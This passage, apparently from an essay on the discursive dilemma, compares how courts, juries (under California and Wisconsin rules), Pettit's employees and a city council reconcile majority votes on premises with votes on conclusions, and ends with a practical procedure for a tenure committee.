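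American courts are stricter. When no majority agrees on the reasons, they look for the narrowest ground shared by the judges on the winning side. Rich and Knowlton give the example of nine judges interpreting a law on hospital funding. Four judges read it as guaranteeing more money to hospitals in large population areas, two as guaranteeing more money to every hospital, and three as guaranteeing nothing. Six judges agree that hospitals in large population areas are guaranteed more money, so lower courts can rely on that. In the contract case, judges 2 and 3 share no ground, so this method yields nothing.

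Rich and Knowlton are right that courts record more than most groups do, but I doubt that this removes the dilemma. Suppose a Canadian court decided the contract case their way. The first defendant wins on the outcome, and the majorities for "contract" and "breach" become precedent. A second defendant with the same contract and the same conduct then comes before a trial judge, who follows both precedents and holds him liable, even though the first defendant won. Keeping both sets of votes therefore postpones the conflict to a later case. Rich and Knowlton admit that on a formal reading the court is still inconsistent.

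### Juries that answer separate questions

A jury normally announces only who wins. A judge in an American civil trial can instead ask for a special verdict, in which the jurors answer written questions about the facts and the judge works out the result. This is the premise-based procedure, with the jury voting on the premises and the judge deducing the conclusion.

The judge can also ask the jury for both a general verdict and answers to specific questions. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the answers are consistent with each other but contradict the verdict, the judge may enter judgment on the answers, send the jury back to deliberate further, or order a new trial. She may not enter judgment on the verdict, so the jurors' answers take priority over it.

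Federal civil juries normally have to be unanimous, which prevents the paradox, because jurors who all accept every premise also accept the conclusion that follows. Many states allow verdicts that are not unanimous, but they differ on whether the same jurors must agree on each question. In California, nine of twelve jurors are enough for each answer, and under the standard jury instructions they need not be the same nine each time. A Wisconsin statute requires the same five-sixths of the jurors to agree on every question needed for the claim.

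The choice between the California and Wisconsin rules can decide a case. Suppose a plaintiff has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Under the California rule, the plaintiff can win even if three jurors reject the first point and three others reject the second, so that only six of the twelve think the plaintiff should win. With three questions, that number can fall to three, and with four it can fall to zero. Under the Wisconsin rule, five-sixths of the jury must accept the plaintiff's whole case, as in a direct vote on liability, so a jury can have enough votes for each answer and still fail to reach a verdict.

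### Should a group's reasons bind it?

Pettit has an argument for the premise-based procedure that doesn't depend on courts. A group with a lasting purpose makes many connected judgments over the years. Eventually its past judgments will imply the answer to a new question, and a majority of its members may prefer the opposite answer. If the group follows the majority each time, its judgments will come to contradict each other, and nobody will be able to rely on what it says or hold it to account. Pettit concludes that the group must reason as a single body would and accept what follows from its earlier judgments. He calls this collectivising reason.

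In Pettit's example, employees have agreed to give up a pay rise for a safety measure if the danger is serious and the measure would work. Suppose they decide by separate majority votes in March that the danger is serious and in May that the measure would work, but in June a majority votes to keep the pay rise. If a new colleague asks why they haven't adopted the measure, the group has no answer consistent with its earlier decisions, although each employee has an answer consistent with their own votes. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post that summarises a 2002 paper by Pettit, applies this to panels of experts. A panel that insists on consistency as a group can reach very different results from one that only expects it of each member.

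The argument is incomplete. Consistency over time requires the employees to give something up in June, but they could give up the finding about the danger instead of the pay rise. The reasons to keep the premises are that the group settled them first and that other people may have acted on them. If an insurer has raised its charges because of the March vote, the employees can hardly withdraw the finding as soon as it costs them money. If nobody outside the group has heard of the finding, they are much freer to reconsider it.

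*The discursive dilemma and public reason* (List, 2006) compares two ideals of group decision-making. On the "minimal liberal account", a group decides only what to do, and members keep their reasons to themselves. This makes agreement easier, because people with very different beliefs can support the same policy without settling why. On the "comprehensive deliberative account", the group also decides on its reasons, which allows it to explain itself but exposes it to the discursive dilemma. List treats these as two ends of a scale, so a group can also ask how many of its reasons it needs to settle together.

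The employees could vote directly on the pay rise. They would then never contradict themselves, and no majority would lose money against its will. The second point is the usual complaint against Pettit, and it is a strong one here, because two of the three employees think the sacrifice is a waste and are still told to give up their own pay for the sake of the group's good name. They might accept the result more readily if they had agreed to the procedure before they knew how the votes would fall, but not every member of a group has had that chance.

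The choice of procedure depends partly on whom the group owes its reasons to. A court owes them to the losing party, who has to pay and may want to appeal, and to everyone who will later rely on the decision. A tenure committee owes them to the candidate. Such groups can't really keep their reasons private, and for them Pettit's argument seems convincing to me. The employees owe an explanation mostly to one another, so voting on the outcome does no obvious harm in a single decision about their own money. It becomes harder to defend if they make the same kind of decision every year. Accuracy can favor either procedure, and so can the risk of insincere votes.

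### The straw-vote method

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit later suggested that a group take a majority vote on each question as it comes up and treat the result as a provisional "straw vote". Someone then checks it against the judgments already on record. If there is a conflict, the members learn which judgments are inconsistent with each other and decide which to revise, rather than following a rule that settles this in advance.

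Rich and Knowlton give an example that suits the premise-based procedure well. Three city councillors agree that the city should close some downtown roads to cars in summer if and only if people will come on foot or by bicycle and shops will keep adequate revenue. Councillor A accepts both conditions, B only the first, and C only the second. In a straw vote, each condition passes two to one, but the closure fails two to one.

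The councillors now know exactly what they disagree about, so they could check the shops' takings from an earlier closure. If the figures convince B that shops would not lose too much, A and B both accept the closure and it passes. If the figures instead convince A that shops would lose too much, the council adopts that finding and keeps the roads open for a reason that two members share. In both cases the contradiction disappears because a councillor has learned something. The premise-based procedure would have closed the roads at once, without giving anyone a reason to look at the figures.

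If nobody changes their mind, the method helps much less. The council has to give up one of its three results, and each councillor will want to give up the one they disagree with, so each result gets one vote to be dropped. They can't settle on a second choice either, because any two councillors disagree on exactly two questions. The council needs a fallback for this case, and following the premises is an obvious one.

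Courts have a further reason to be wary of the method, since a court has to derive its verdict from its findings. A council, by contrast, may reopen a forecast about shops because it dislikes the decision that follows from it.

### Running the procedure in a committee

A committee using the procedure needs to do most of the work before it discusses a case. Suppose a seven-member committee grants tenure to candidates who meet its standards for research, teaching and service.

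1. Write down the decision, the premises and the rule that connects them. The committee should also write each premise in its opposite form, "fails to meet the standard", and see whether anyone's view of the method changes, as it did in Bonnefon's experiments.

2. Test the list. Three premises have eight combinations of answers, which fit on one sheet of paper. Each combination has to be possible, and each has to lead to exactly one decision. If the rules also say that excellent research makes up for weak service, "excellent research" has to go on the list as a premise of its own. The test then needs another look, because nobody can have excellent research that fails to meet the ordinary standard.

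3. Decide what to do if the result goes against every member's own conclusion, as it can with three premises. A reasonable rule is to hold one more discussion and a second vote on the premises, and then to accept the result.

4. Settle ties, and remember absences. A committee of seven becomes a committee of six when someone is ill, much as Canada's nine judges became six in *Tutton*. The committee should therefore decide beforehand whether a tied premise passes or fails.

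5. Vote on all the premises at the same time, in writing, and require an answer to each. A member who thinks the candidate's research is too weak will be tempted to leave the other two lines blank, since for her the case is over. Her answers still count, as they did for the four justices in *Fulminante* who had no need of the third question. Simultaneous ballots also prevent members from adjusting their later answers to the earlier results, though they can't stop anyone from voting insincerely.

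6. Count the votes on each premise and read off the decision from the sheet. The committee shouldn't then vote on tenure itself, even as a formality, because a majority might say no and it would be back in the paradox with the candidate waiting outside. If the university's statutes require a final vote, members should agree beforehand that it only confirms the result, as Judge Ambro's did. The minutes should give the count for each premise. A candidate who loses on teaching by four votes to three has learned what to work on, and that one vote would have changed the result.
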